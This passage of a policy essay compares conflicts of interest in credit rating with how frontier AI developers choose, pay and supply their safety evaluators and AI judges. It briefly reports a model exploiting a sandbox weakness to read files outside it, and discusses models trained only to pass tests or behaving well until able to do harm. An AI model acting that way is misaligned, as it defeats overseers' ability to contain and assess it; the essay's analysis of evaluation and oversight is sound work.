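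The same law required issuers of pooled securities to get two ratings. Griffin and colleagues' results for CDOs give some reason to doubt that this requirement helps, because a second AAA from a competing agency had offered investors no extra protection.

### Why issuers still pay

No government forced the agencies to go back to charging investors. Copying, the original difficulty with charging investors, is even easier now than it was in 1970. Investor-paid agencies can be biased too, when regulated investors want high grades. A law that made investors pay would also have raised costs for pension funds and insurers, whose support it would have needed.

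The alternatives also required someone else to take responsibility. An assignment board would have had to defend its choice whenever an agency it picked made a serious mistake, whereas issuer-pays allowed the SEC to avoid making such choices. The market that had caused the trouble had also almost disappeared, and ordinary corporate ratings seemed to work well enough.

The issuer-pays model survived although no one had shown that it was harmless. Under it, issuers fund ratings that everyone can read, and the people best placed to replace it had only modest reasons to do so.

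### Ratings since the reforms

If the reforms and lawsuits had cured the conflict of interest, agencies should have stopped sparing clients for whom a downgrade was expensive. Herpfer and Maturana tested this in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* using performance-sensitive debt, their term for corporate loans whose interest rates depend on the borrower's rating. The part of this market linked only to ratings was worth about $900 billion.

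Disney's $2.25 billion credit line illustrates the test. A downgrade from A+ to A would have left Disney's interest rate unchanged, but a further downgrade to A- would have added 0.01 percentage points, or up to $225,000 a year. An agency that considers only credit risk should not be influenced by which of these downgrades costs its client money.

When the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a downgrade in a given quarter was 0.67 percentage points lower, a reduction of 26 percent from the average. The effect was larger for clients likely to bring the agency more profit, and when that agency's rating determined the interest rate. Agencies also took longer to make the expensive downgrades they did make.

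The pattern remained when Herpfer and Maturana compared the same loan at different times, after its terms had been fixed. They found the same reluctance with companies hit by a sharp fall in commodity prices, which those companies could hardly have hidden from an agency. Both results count against the explanation that companies accept such loans because they privately know that their finances are sound. A borrower's higher interest bill cannot easily justify the reluctance either, since it makes the company a slightly worse risk.

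Herpfer and Maturana found that the pattern was largely stable from 2001 to 2016 and did not weaken after the government's settlements with S&P and Moody's. This is some of the best evidence that the conflict outlasted the reforms, and it comes from ordinary companies, where the agencies had claimed there was no problem. The banks that made the loans had noticed the conflict, and charged about 6 percent more interest where the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher. They also sold those loans sooner, to investors who demanded less compensation for the conflict.

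Evidence from pooled securities is more mixed. In the first months of the Covid pandemic, agencies downgraded about a quarter of the loans inside collateralized loan obligations (CLOs), which are CDOs made of corporate loans, but only about 2 percent of the CLO tranches. John Griffin and Jordan Nickerson applied S&P's own modeling criteria to these deals and found that 8 percent of the AAA tranches did not meet them.

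Junior tranches are meant to absorb losses, so the contrast between loans and tranches does not by itself discredit the ratings. A AAA tranche that fails the agency's own criteria is harder to defend. Still, 92 percent passed during a severe shock, which compares well with the mortgage CDOs of 2006. The AAA tranches also kept paying, though government support for the economy helped, and one recovery does not prove that the ratings were right.

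### Ratings that only a few people see

While regulators tried to make public ratings more transparent, US life insurers turned to private letter ratings, which an agency shows only to the issuer and selected investors. Their holdings of privately rated debt grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, about 12 percent of their bonds. Three smaller agencies, Egan-Jones, Kroll and Morningstar DBRS, supply most of these ratings. The biggest agencies rated roughly 1,000 private securities in both 2019 and 2023, while the number rated by smaller agencies rose from about 2,000 to about 7,000, according to International Monetary Fund figures reported by Institutional Investor.

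Insurers care about ratings because their regulators still use them. According to SFA's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025), roughly 80 percent of insurers' fixed-income securities get their regulatory grade automatically from an agency's rating. A private rating counts the same as a public one.

In 2021 the NAIC replaced six broad categories of bonds with twenty narrower ones. Under the old rules, insurers tended to buy the riskiest bonds in each category, because those bonds paid more interest but didn't require more capital. The table shows how much capital an insurer had to hold against a $100 million bond, before adjustments for the rest of its portfolio.

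| Rating | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | $390,000 | $160,000 |
| A- | $390,000 | $1.02 million |
| BBB | $1.26 million | About $1.5 million |
| BB+ | $4.46 million | $3.15 million |
| BB- | $4.46 million | $6.02 million |

The new rules matched capital to risk more closely, but they also made almost every rating notch worth money to insurers. An upgrade from A- to AAA would now save an insurer $860,000 on a bond, whereas before 2021 it would have saved nothing.

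Gschossmann, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* that the insurers whose required capital rose most moved furthest into privately rated bonds, especially if they had little capital to spare. They did not move toward privately sold bonds with public ratings, so the private rating apparently attracted them rather than some advantage of private lending in general.

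The researchers then compared bonds from the same issuer in the same quarter, controlling for differences such as maturity and security. The privately rated bonds had capital charges 1.9 percentage points lower. But among bonds with the same rating, the privately rated ones paid almost one percentage point more interest. The insurers most exposed to the new rules appeared to have made their portfolios safer, but about half of that improvement disappeared when the researchers corrected for inflated private ratings.

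### The Columbia study and Kroll's reply

Higher interest could compensate investors for something other than default risk, so it helps to look at losses. In *Rating Without Market Discipline* (2026), Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School used insurers' annual filings, which have identified privately rated bonds since 2018. They checked how often insurers later wrote down a bond after ceasing to expect full recovery of its value.

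Privately rated bonds were about twice as likely to suffer such a loss as publicly rated bonds with the same grade, according to The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*. The loss rates were below 1 percent, but the years were fairly good. The privately rated bonds were also downgraded less often, although bonds that lose money more often should be downgraded more often.

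Li and colleagues measured how fast the loss rate rises from one public grade to the next, and calculated that privately rated bonds performed like bonds with public ratings two to three notches lower. A bond with a private BBB rating was about as risky as one with a public rating of BB+ or BB, which is junk. They estimated that insurers would need about $4.5 billion more capital if private ratings matched the bonds' performance.

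Kroll responded within days through Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026), who objected that a write-down is an accounting decision and does not necessarily mean a default. The study also counted tiny and huge write-downs the same, and its data did not identify which agency had rated each bond. Their strongest objection was to the capital estimate, which lowered every private rating by two notches. Much of the clearest evidence came from speculative-grade bonds, which make up only about a tenth of privately rated bonds. Kroll also pointed out that the missing capital, which it cited as $4 billion, was only about 0.5 percent of the industry's capital.

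Kroll sells these ratings and has an interest in defending them, but several of its points are sound. The missing capital is small for the industry as a whole. It would matter more for some insurers with ties to investment firms, which hold more than 20 percent of their rated portfolios in privately rated assets. The objection to write-downs is less persuasive. Insurers decide when to recognize a loss, and they can probably postpone it more easily on a bond with no market price. If so, the study understates the problem.

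### How much of the gap is illiquidity

*Market Knows Best*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper by Drexler and Polacek (2026), offered a partly innocent explanation for apparent rating inflation. Investors may demand more interest on a bond because it is hard to sell, which a rating is not supposed to measure. Studies that infer rating inflation from interest rates alone will therefore exaggerate it.

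Drexler and Polacek first compared the yields on bonds that life insurers bought between 2020 and 2025. At the same rating, privately rated bonds yielded 1.26 percentage points more than public ones. That is close to the 1.20-point gap between public bonds rated A- and BBB-, which are three notches apart.

They then compared defaults, counting a bond as defaulted if insurers later reported it in the lowest regulatory category. Privately rated bonds were 0.5 percentage points more likely to default than comparable publicly rated ones, a difference of about one rating notch. They also used insurers' sales to measure the discount sellers had to accept. When an insurer sold an entire holding, the discount was about 0.47 points of yield larger if the rating was private.

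| Part of the extra yield | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Higher default risk, about one notch | 0.57 |
| Harder to sell | 0.47 |
| Unexplained | 0.22 |
| Total | 1.26 |

(The first figure is the difference in yield between public BBB and BBB- bonds, so the split is only approximate.)

Illiquidity therefore explains a substantial part of the three-notch gap on average, but it doesn't justify the safer ratings. Among bonds rated BBB+ or better, default rates differed by 1.3 percentage points, which Drexler and Polacek equate to three notches by itself. Among riskier bonds, default rates were almost the same.

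That is nearly the opposite of what Kroll concluded from the Columbia study, where the clearest gap was among speculative-grade bonds. The studies defined bad outcomes differently, and bad outcomes were rare. Drexler and Polacek had only 64 defaults of privately rated bonds, so a few bonds could change which ratings appear too generous. There is fairly good evidence that private ratings have been too generous overall, but weaker evidence about which ones.

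Drexler and Polacek found that a private rating no longer predicted more defaults once they controlled for the bond's yield. The insurers that bought these bonds had demanded enough interest to cover the extra risk, so they evidently did not believe the ratings, but the regulator's formula used them at face value. Drexler and Polacek therefore treat the inflated ratings as a problem for regulation rather than for market efficiency. The people at risk are policyholders, who rely on the insurer's capital and never see the rating.

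Private letter ratings are an imperfect test of how secrecy affects ratings, because they come mostly from smaller agencies trying to gain business, and the payer may also differ. Drexler and Polacek say the investor pays, while Kroll discloses that it takes fees from issuers and insurers, among others. Kroll and Morningstar both say they apply the same standards to public and private ratings. Researchers could test this by comparing one agency's public and private ratings of similar bonds, but the insurers' filings do not name the agency.

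Still, the episode casts doubt on the idea that investor payment would solve the problem. Egan-Jones, the investor-paid agency that Fazeli studied, now rates private debt for insurers that gain from high grades. Gschossmann and colleagues cite research by Bonsall and others that found Egan-Jones's ratings more optimistic than its competitors'. A private market also has no outside investors to complain.

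### What insurance regulators have done

Earlier, in 2024, NAIC researchers had published a study of 109 securities that NAIC staff had graded and that later received private ratings. ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024) reported that about 97 percent got a better grade from the private rating agency, and that the average improvement was 2.74 notches. The gap was 3.01 notches at small agencies and 1.9 at large ones, according to The DESK's *Rules & Ratings*.

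These figures probably exaggerate the typical inflation. An insurer has little reason to replace the regulator's grade unless it expects a better one, so the sample would show large improvements even if the agencies were unbiased on average. But this selection is itself rating shopping, and it reduces the insurer's required capital just as effectively as catering does.

In May 2025, after complaints from the industry, the NAIC withdrew the study. NAIC (2025) said that the study needed "further editorial work" and that readers could misconstrue the information. The NAIC had not published a new version by June 2026. The Financial Times' *Are insurers becoming dangerously addicted to private credit ratings?* said that a backlash from private capital groups and newer rating agencies forced the withdrawal. The study was the regulator's own independent check on the certifiers, and the firms being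 checked helped to get it withdrawn.

In October 2025 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, published *The transformation of the life insurance industry* by Aquilina, Garavito and colleagues (2025). They warned that private ratings of insurers' loans may have been systematically inflated, and that this could add to the danger of fire sales in a crisis (Harris and Healy, 2025, *BIS flags risk of inflated private loan credit ratings*). If agencies suddenly corrected inflated ratings during a crisis, insurers would need more capital and might have to sell bonds that few people want to buy.

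The NAIC has responded mainly by requiring insurers, since 2022, to file a report explaining the reasoning behind each private rating. From 2024, a bond without this report could be treated as if rated CCC. Compliance was poor at first, and NAIC staff (2025) noted that a "very large number" of private ratings had lacked the report at the end of the previous year. But Drexler and Polacek found that the link between the 2021 capital rules and the use of private ratings had disappeared by 2025, as we would expect if scrutiny had made ratings harder to inflate. Even so, insurers' total holdings of privately rated bonds kept growing.

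In August 2024 an NAIC committee also voted to let its staff override a rating they consider too optimistic, but only if their own assessment differs by three or more notches, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *NAIC 2024 Summer National Meeting*. That threshold would let staff override the most inflated ratings, but not many of those with the two- or three-notch inflation that the Columbia researchers estimated. The power was due to take effect in January 2026. KBRA, as Kroll's agency is now known, reported a delay, but by August officials described the system as operational, according to the minutes in the NAIC's *Invested Assets (E) Task Force* (2026).

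A broader plan would vet the agencies themselves and could bar those with persistent problems. The accounting firm PwC has been helping to design it, and in August 2026 the regulators sent the draft back for revision. Around the same time, the Treasury discussed private ratings with insurers, and the SEC was examining Egan-Jones.

The pressure increased in September, after two insurers under federal investigation disclosed that they had failed to label more than $20 billion of loans as involving affiliated companies. Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned whether state regulators could keep up. The NAIC replied by citing its new powers as evidence that the state system was adapting as it should (Insurance Journal, *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren*, 2026). In late October, life insurers were resisting another proposed change, to the capital rules for asset-backed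 securities (St. Clair, *NAIC proposal hints at wider scrutiny of insurer investments*, 2026).

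## AI developers who choose and pay their own safety evaluators

Outside evaluators test some of the leading AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a user make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They also test for dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving users. The public cannot check for these itself, so the evaluators serve as certifiers, much as rating agencies do. Like the agencies, they depend on the companies they assess, though not always for money.

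### How outside evaluation works

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveys the market as of December 2025. Its co-authors include staff of several evaluation organizations, which would gain from more demand for audits, but the survey is quite critical of current practice.

Only a few hundred people worked full time on evaluating frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, had 21 to 50 staff. Apollo Research, which looks mainly for deception, had 15 to 20. Among government evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had much less.

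AI developers usually decide whether to have an outside evaluation and who does it. The main exception is a European code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories agree to independent evaluation if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed. Private evaluators get their money partly from philanthropy and partly from the developers.

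Most evaluators can only send questions to a model and study its answers, as any customer can. A few get more access, such as to a version without the usual safeguards or to the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Evaluators seldom have more than a few weeks, and sometimes they have only days. The developer may also change the model during the test without telling them.

Evaluators usually negotiate a separate, confidential contract with each developer. These contracts give developers considerable influence over what evaluators test and what they can publish. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testing without naming the testers, while OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with evaluators.

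Developers have leverage even over evaluators funded entirely by donors, because those evaluators still need permission to test the next model before its release. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may therefore avoid findings that could lead developers to deny them access. This is a reasonable inference from the incentives, but there is much less evidence for it than there is for rating agencies. Evaluators publish too few comparable verdicts for anyone to repeat Efing and Hau's comparison of how different agencies treated the same client.

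### How much an evaluation can establish

A AAA rating at least refers to a known scale. Brundage and colleagues proposed a similar scale for AI evaluations, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels describe how much a reader can trust an auditor's conclusion, whether or not it is favorable.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | What the audit could detect |
|---|---|---|---|
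| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | One system, through its ordinary interface, with limited internal information | Obvious dangers and gaps, if the developer's statements are true |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some of the system's inner workings, internal safety documents, staff in several departments | Subtler errors, including some in how the company works |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions | Many attempts to mislead the auditor |
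| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything above, plus hardware and surprise inspections | Any significant deception |

In January 2026, the best existing work was at the first level. One example was METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues recommended the second level as the next goal for the most advanced developers. They thought the third and fourth might become feasible in 2027 if heavy investment began soon.

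Brundage and colleagues propose independence rules that resemble those for financial auditors. A lead auditor should own no shares in the developer, and no audit firm should depend heavily on one client. Standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop for a favorable auditor, and an oversight body would inspect the auditors' work. Payment should not depend on the verdict, but they accept that this is not enough, since an auditor may still worry about the next contract. They list other ways to pay auditors, including through insurers, a fund run by regulators, or a levy on the whole industry, but recommend none because there is little evidence on which works best.

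### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on the developer's employees, who can explain a strange result or point out what a document omits. This dependence became the subject of a public dispute in October 2026, after OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR in an investigation of a July security breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

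OpenAI said the three researchers had committed a "breach of trust" and that an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. ABC News reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

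In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three wrote that they had followed the company's norms at the time, and denied being the source of a press leak. They said the firings had left former colleagues afraid to do things that had been normal until then, including consulting independent safety organizations.

The public statements do not show who is right. A developer has good reasons to control what its staff disclose, even to a friendly evaluator. But if the rules were as unclear as the researchers say, the firings could weaken outside evaluation whatever OpenAI's motives were. Employees who are unsure what they may disclose will tell evaluators less, and the evaluators may never learn what they missed. Rating agencies had a similar weakness, since they relied on information from issuers and accepted no duty to verify it.

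The researchers' careers also show how small the field is. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, and Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute. Brundage and colleagues favor a waiting period for people who move between evaluators and developers, in either direction, but concede that a long one might be too restrictive when so few experts are available.

### Proposals to license private verifiers

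Several proposals would make outside evaluation more formal without having government officials do it. In one, which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls regulatory markets, the government would set safety outcomes and license private regulators to secure them, and AI developers would have to buy one regulator's services. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued for a similar system, which he compares to bank supervision, and the nonprofit Fathom turned his version into model legislation.

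These private bodies are usually called independent verification organizations, or IVOs. Supporters argue that agencies understand frontier AI less well than developers do, and that rules written in advance soon become outdated. They say private verifiers would be closer to the technology, and competition would encourage them to improve their methods.

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, describes three bills that would apply the idea.

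| Bill | Role of the private verifier | What the developer would gain | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | Set safety standards, with accreditation from the state attorney general | Protection from some lawsuits | Failed in 2026 |
| Connecticut's AI law | Certify developers, in a pilot with up to five approved verifiers | Help in court, but not full protection | Enacted in spring 2026 |
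| Federal FRONTIER Act | Audit how the largest developers manage risk, and report to federal overseers | Compliance with the law | Introduced in July 2026 |

Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, with Democrat Lori Trahan among the original cosponsors. The bill would give AI developers duties that depend on their size, including reporting incidents and assessing catastrophic risks. It would also set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI has endorsed the bill, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A large developer could reasonably prefer one national rule to many state ones, so OpenAI's endorsement does not mean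 the bill's audits would be weak.

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). As of early December, there was no sign that the House had voted on the FRONTIER Act. If Congress does not pass it before the next Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

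### Weil's objection and the proponents' replies

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that these schemes would repeat the rating agencies' conflict of interest. Developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers, so competition, which is supposed to improve the verifiers, would instead reward the lenient ones.

Protecting certified developers from lawsuits makes this worse, in Weil's view. A developer that is liable for any harm it causes has reason to reduce risk in every way that is worth the cost, while one protected by a certificate has reason to do only what earns the certificate.

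Proponents reply that the government could revoke the license of any verifier that was too lenient. In the earlier example of a boom, an agency gained 20 from leniency and expected to lose only 9. If a valuable license raised its future profits from 100 to 250, the expected loss would rise to 22.5, and leniency would no longer be profitable. But if the regulator recognized only one lenient verdict in 50, instead of one in ten, the expected loss would fall to 4.5, and the threat of revocation would do little to deter leniency.

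Weil doubts that regulators would recognize many. Regulators would need enough expertise to question technical judgments and enough independence to resist powerful companies. A government with such a regulator would have much less need for private verifiers.

This probably overstates the expertise required. A regulator that re-tests a sample of systems needs fewer experts than one that tests them all, and the UK institute shows that a government can hire a substantial technical staff. Independence may be harder to secure than expertise. The NAIC, for example, withdrew its study of private ratings after the industry complained.

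Proponents also point to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests electrical and other products for safety. Manufacturers pay for the tests, yet people trust the UL mark on billions of products. Weil replies that UL began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned, and earned its authority while it answered to them. Manufacturers pay now, but a dangerous product would usually hurt their customers, who therefore want rigorous tests. Frontier AI, however, can harm people who never bought or used it. For example, an AI system could attack a company's computers without harming the system's developer or user.

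That difference matters, but it cannot fully explain UL's success. The investors who bought mortgage bonds also bore their own losses, and their demand for safety did not keep the rating agencies honest. UL probably also benefits from testing products whose faults are easier to see. A badly designed heater will start fires in some of the many homes that use it, while an unsound bond rated AAA can look safe for years.

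### Putting an insurer's money at risk

Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurers do the verifying. An insurer would lose money on claims if it underestimated the risk, and lose the client to a competitor if it overestimated it. It could hire the same experts an IVO would, or pay an independent firm that would answer to the insurer instead of the developer.

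The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay, without having to judge which AI models were safe. Policies would run for a year at a time and cover the developer as a whole. A major change, such as training a new frontier model or releasing a model for anyone to download and modify, would trigger a new assessment. Insurers would charge more when they could not tell how risky a system was, so developers would save money by disclosing more about their systems.

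Car insurance is Weil's main precedent. Nearly every US state requires drivers to insure against harm to others, and insurers fund an institute that rates cars partly on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. Insurers have a financial reason to protect pedestrians, who do not choose or pay for the car, because insurers pay their claims.

Insurers have no long record of AI disasters to base premiums on. Weil answers that they covered satellites before there was any history of satellite losses, and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. Insurers can start with cautious prices and adjust them.

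AIG is a serious counterexample, however, because it had its own money at stake and still misjudged the risk of mortgage securities. An insurer with a strong reason to estimate risk correctly may still lack the data to do so. A manager who wins business with low premiums may also have left before the claims arrive. Weil accepts that bearing the risk is not sufficient, and would require insurers to hold enough capital for the losses they cover.

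The largest risks are a more basic problem, as Weil acknowledges. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more. Suppose the chance of such a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 a year, and the insurer has $10 billion:

expected cost to society = 0.0001 × $16 trillion = $1.6 billion a year

expected cost to the insurer = 0.0001 × $10 billion = $1 million a year

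The insurer can lose only what it has, so the premium would reflect less than a thousandth of the risk. Weil writes that an insurer would have no more at stake in a catastrophe than a paid auditor would.

Weil proposes other measures for these risks. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones, and public authorities would monitor the dangers that premiums do not reflect. Every frontier developer could share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them caused, as US nuclear operators do after a reactor accident. Courts could also impose punitive damages for near misses.

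Weil adds that many precautions against ordinary losses, such as better security and closer monitoring, would also make catastrophes less likely. That is plausible for stolen models and containment failures, but less so for dangers that cause no small losses first, such as a model that behaves well until it can do serious harm.

### Why strict liability transfers badly

A simpler way to put a verifier's money at risk would be to make it pay whenever a system it approved caused harm, even if the verifier had been careful. Partnoy and other scholars have proposed versions of this rule, called strict liability, for certifiers in financial markets. Langenbucher (2026) argues in *AI Gatekeepers* that it would suit AI certifiers badly.

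Financial auditors work with terms such as "going concern" that have a fairly settled meaning, whereas AI researchers still disagree about what "fairness" or "explainability" requires. Lawsuits against AI verifiers would therefore have unpredictable outcomes, and insurance for verifiers would be expensive. Cautious verifiers might respond by demanding precautions that were not worth the cost.

AI certifiers also see only part of what they certify. A certifier that tested for a single problem, such as bias, may have had little access to the data or the model, but the public may read its certificate as approval of the whole product. Strict liability would then make the certifier pay for harms that the developer was better placed to prevent.

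Langenbucher illustrates how liability works in practice with the French company PIP, which filled breast implants with industrial silicone. PIP had chosen a German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, which approved its compliance with European safety rules. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine the implants or check the company's business records. Germany's highest civil court then found that TÜV had met its obligations, while French courts held it liable for negligence in the same case. EU rules now require unannounced visits.

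Much like an AAL-1 auditor, TÜV relied heavily on what the company told it. More liability might have made TÜV investigate more thoroughly, but a duty to inspect the factory unannounced was a more direct remedy.

Weil's insurer would also pay for harm that it had carefully tried to prevent. But it could limit its exposure, charge for the risk, and refuse coverage if the developer withheld information. These protections answer part of Langenbucher's argument, but an insurer would still struggle to price claims if nobody knows when a court will hold the developer liable.

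Langenbucher would rely more on accreditation, using the EU's rules for product certifiers as a model. Under the EU's AI Act, accredited certifiers must be independent of the companies they assess and may not sell them consulting. But the act lets most companies assess their own systems, and those that do use an accredited certifier can usually choose which one, so the most important conflict of interest remains.

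### How closely AI evaluation resembles credit rating

AI evaluators have even fewer possible clients than the agencies that rated mortgage securities, and those agencies could also rely on their corporate business. Brundage and colleagues report that in other professions, a client that supplies 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees may threaten its independence. If a firm audited only frontier developers, it would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each one below 15 percent. With five, each would supply 20 percent. The firm could also audit smaller AI companies, but it might then care less about frontier work than about clients who wanted an easy certificate.

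New evaluators have another reason to be lenient. Langenbucher points out that a start-up has no reputation to lose, so it may profit from favoring clients before it has earned anyone's trust. Established accounting firms have reputations to protect, but they may sell consulting to the companies they audit, as the Indian rating agencies did.

Repeat business matters at least as much as it did for ratings, because developers keep updating and replacing their models. An evaluator that upsets a developer could lose access to all of its future models. Frenkel's theory of a private reputation for leniency fits this market well because it has so few developers. But qualified evaluators are also scarce, so some can choose which systems to assess. A developer that wants a respected evaluator's name on its safety report may have few to choose from.

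AI evaluations currently differ from credit ratings most in the legal value of a pass. A high rating let banks and insurers hold less capital, so it was valuable even when nobody believed it. For most frontier models, a favorable evaluation mainly improves the developer's public image, and a developer that dislikes the evaluator can often release the model without an evaluation. This leaves outside evaluation weak, but it also limits what a developer would pay for an inflated result.

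SB 813 would have given certified developers protection from lawsuits. That protection could have made a certificate more valuable without making it more accurate, as SEC recognition did for DBRS's ratings. The FRONTIER Act, as Weil describes it, carries less of this risk because verifiers would report to federal overseers and the audit would not protect the developer from lawsuits. But developers would still have to hire a verifier, so verifiers could attract clients by being lenient.

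Under confidential contracts, developers can already choose which results to publish. This differs somewhat from rating shopping because AI evaluators often test for different dangers, so a good result on deception does not replace a bad one on biological weapons. Developers can also fix a problem before the results come out. This helps if the fix makes the system safer, but a developer might only train the model to pass that test, much as banks adjusted CDOs until they met an agency's criteria. Langenbucher proposes that evaluators publish their methods and give each system a short certificate or score. That would help outsiders interpret the results, but they would also need to know about evaluations the developer kept private.

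Some errors in AI safety evaluations come to light much sooner than errors in bond ratings. If an evaluator concludes that a model will refuse to give instructions for a cyberattack, users may prove it wrong within hours of release. Conclusions about rare catastrophes and deliberate deception are harder to check, as AAA ratings were, because a long period without trouble is weak evidence that they were right. The evaluator may also have reported only that it found no evidence of danger in a three-week test, which remains true whatever happens later. If a disaster does occur, the developer may already have changed the model, so the evaluator can fairly reply that it tested a different one.

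## Using AI systems to certify the safety of AI

AI systems now do much of the testing of other AI systems, because a thorough test produces more text than people can read. In September 2026 Anthropic released a model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company generated tens of thousands of test transcripts, while its experts read hundreds and used AI models extensively to help with the review.

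An AI judge is a model that scores another model's behavior. Although nobody pays the judge, the conflict of interest that distorted credit ratings can remain, because the company being assessed may have trained the judge, chosen it and decided what score counts as a pass.

### Who supplies the judge

The developer's influence depends on who runs the assessment and whose model does the judging.

| Who assesses, and with what | Who selects the judge | What could bias it | Who could notice |
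|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, with its own model | The developer | Shared training, and the developer's wish to release | Mainly the developer's staff |
| An outside evaluator, with the developer's model | The evaluator, from the versions on offer | Shared training, and changes the developer makes to the judge | The evaluator, if it also tries other judges |
| An outside evaluator, with unrelated models | The evaluator | Errors common to most models, and the evaluator's need for future access | Anyone who can get the transcripts and rerun the judges |

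A developer that assesses its next model with its current one controls every step, and outsiders see only what it publishes.

An outside evaluator may use the developer's model to judge a frontier model, because doing this well requires a capable model and few companies make one. The evaluation can then have the same blind spots as the developer's model, even if the evaluator takes no money from the developer.

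Unrelated models avoid that link, but they may still share errors with the model they assess, since developers often train on similar text with similar methods. The evaluator also needs the developer's permission to test the next model, as paid human evaluators do.

### How Anthropic uses its own models

*Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of Anthropic's documentation for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes the company's main alignment test. An investigator model puts the model under test into simulated situations, playing the user and making up the results of the tested model's actions. It can also rewind a conversation and try a different approach. A separate judge model scores the tested model's behavior on about 30 dimensions. Each tested model goes through 2,300 sessions, based on about 1,150 scenarios that people wrote.

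Anthropic was referring to scores on this audit when it called Claude Opus 5 its "most aligned model to date" in July 2026. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Opus 5 on the audit in September, so newer models do not always score better.

Anthropic also had a Claude model review the assessment itself. For Mythos 5.1, it used an older model, Claude Mythos 5, with access to many of the company's internal Slack channels. Anthropic called this an "experimental source of additional assurance", and its June 2026 system card has a section with the same title. A reviewer that can read internal messages might find a result that the published document leaves out, but Anthropic trained this reviewer and decided what it could read.

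Later in September, Anthropic measured how much of its own research AI was taking over. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also covers how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured AI's share of the work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, messages and documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how each kind of task was done, and a separate Claude model then rated each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By this measure, Claude led about 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

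So a Claude model graded how much Claude had done. It is hard to say whether bias would raise or lower the figure, because a high one might impress investors but alarm regulators. An outsider could not redo the calculation without the company's internal records.

Monitoring of AI agents is also largely automated. IT之家 reported that one system flagged about 100,000 transcripts each week for a closer look and passed roughly the 50 most urgent to people. People therefore saw about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, chosen by the automated ranking.

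Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to its own risk assessment teams'. METR has already had unusually deep access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a plausible reason. METR could still publish its main conclusions. But readers have to trust its interpretation of evidence they cannot see, and METR acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

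The access did give METR enough information to question the company's position. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Researchers without access can check much less. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The reviewers assessed how transparent and verifiable the cards were without testing the models, a method that can identify missing numbers but would often fail to detect errors in the reported ones.

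Anthropic acknowledged that external evaluators had caught its recent incidents and its internal evaluations had missed them. In one incident, a partner saw the new model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. The partner then discovered that the previous model had used the same exploit.

### What takes the place of the fee

Issuers paid the rating agencies' fees, so they could reward a favorable rating and punish an unfavorable one. A developer has more direct control over an AI judge that it trains or selects. It can retrain the judge, replace it, or lower the score that counts as a pass.

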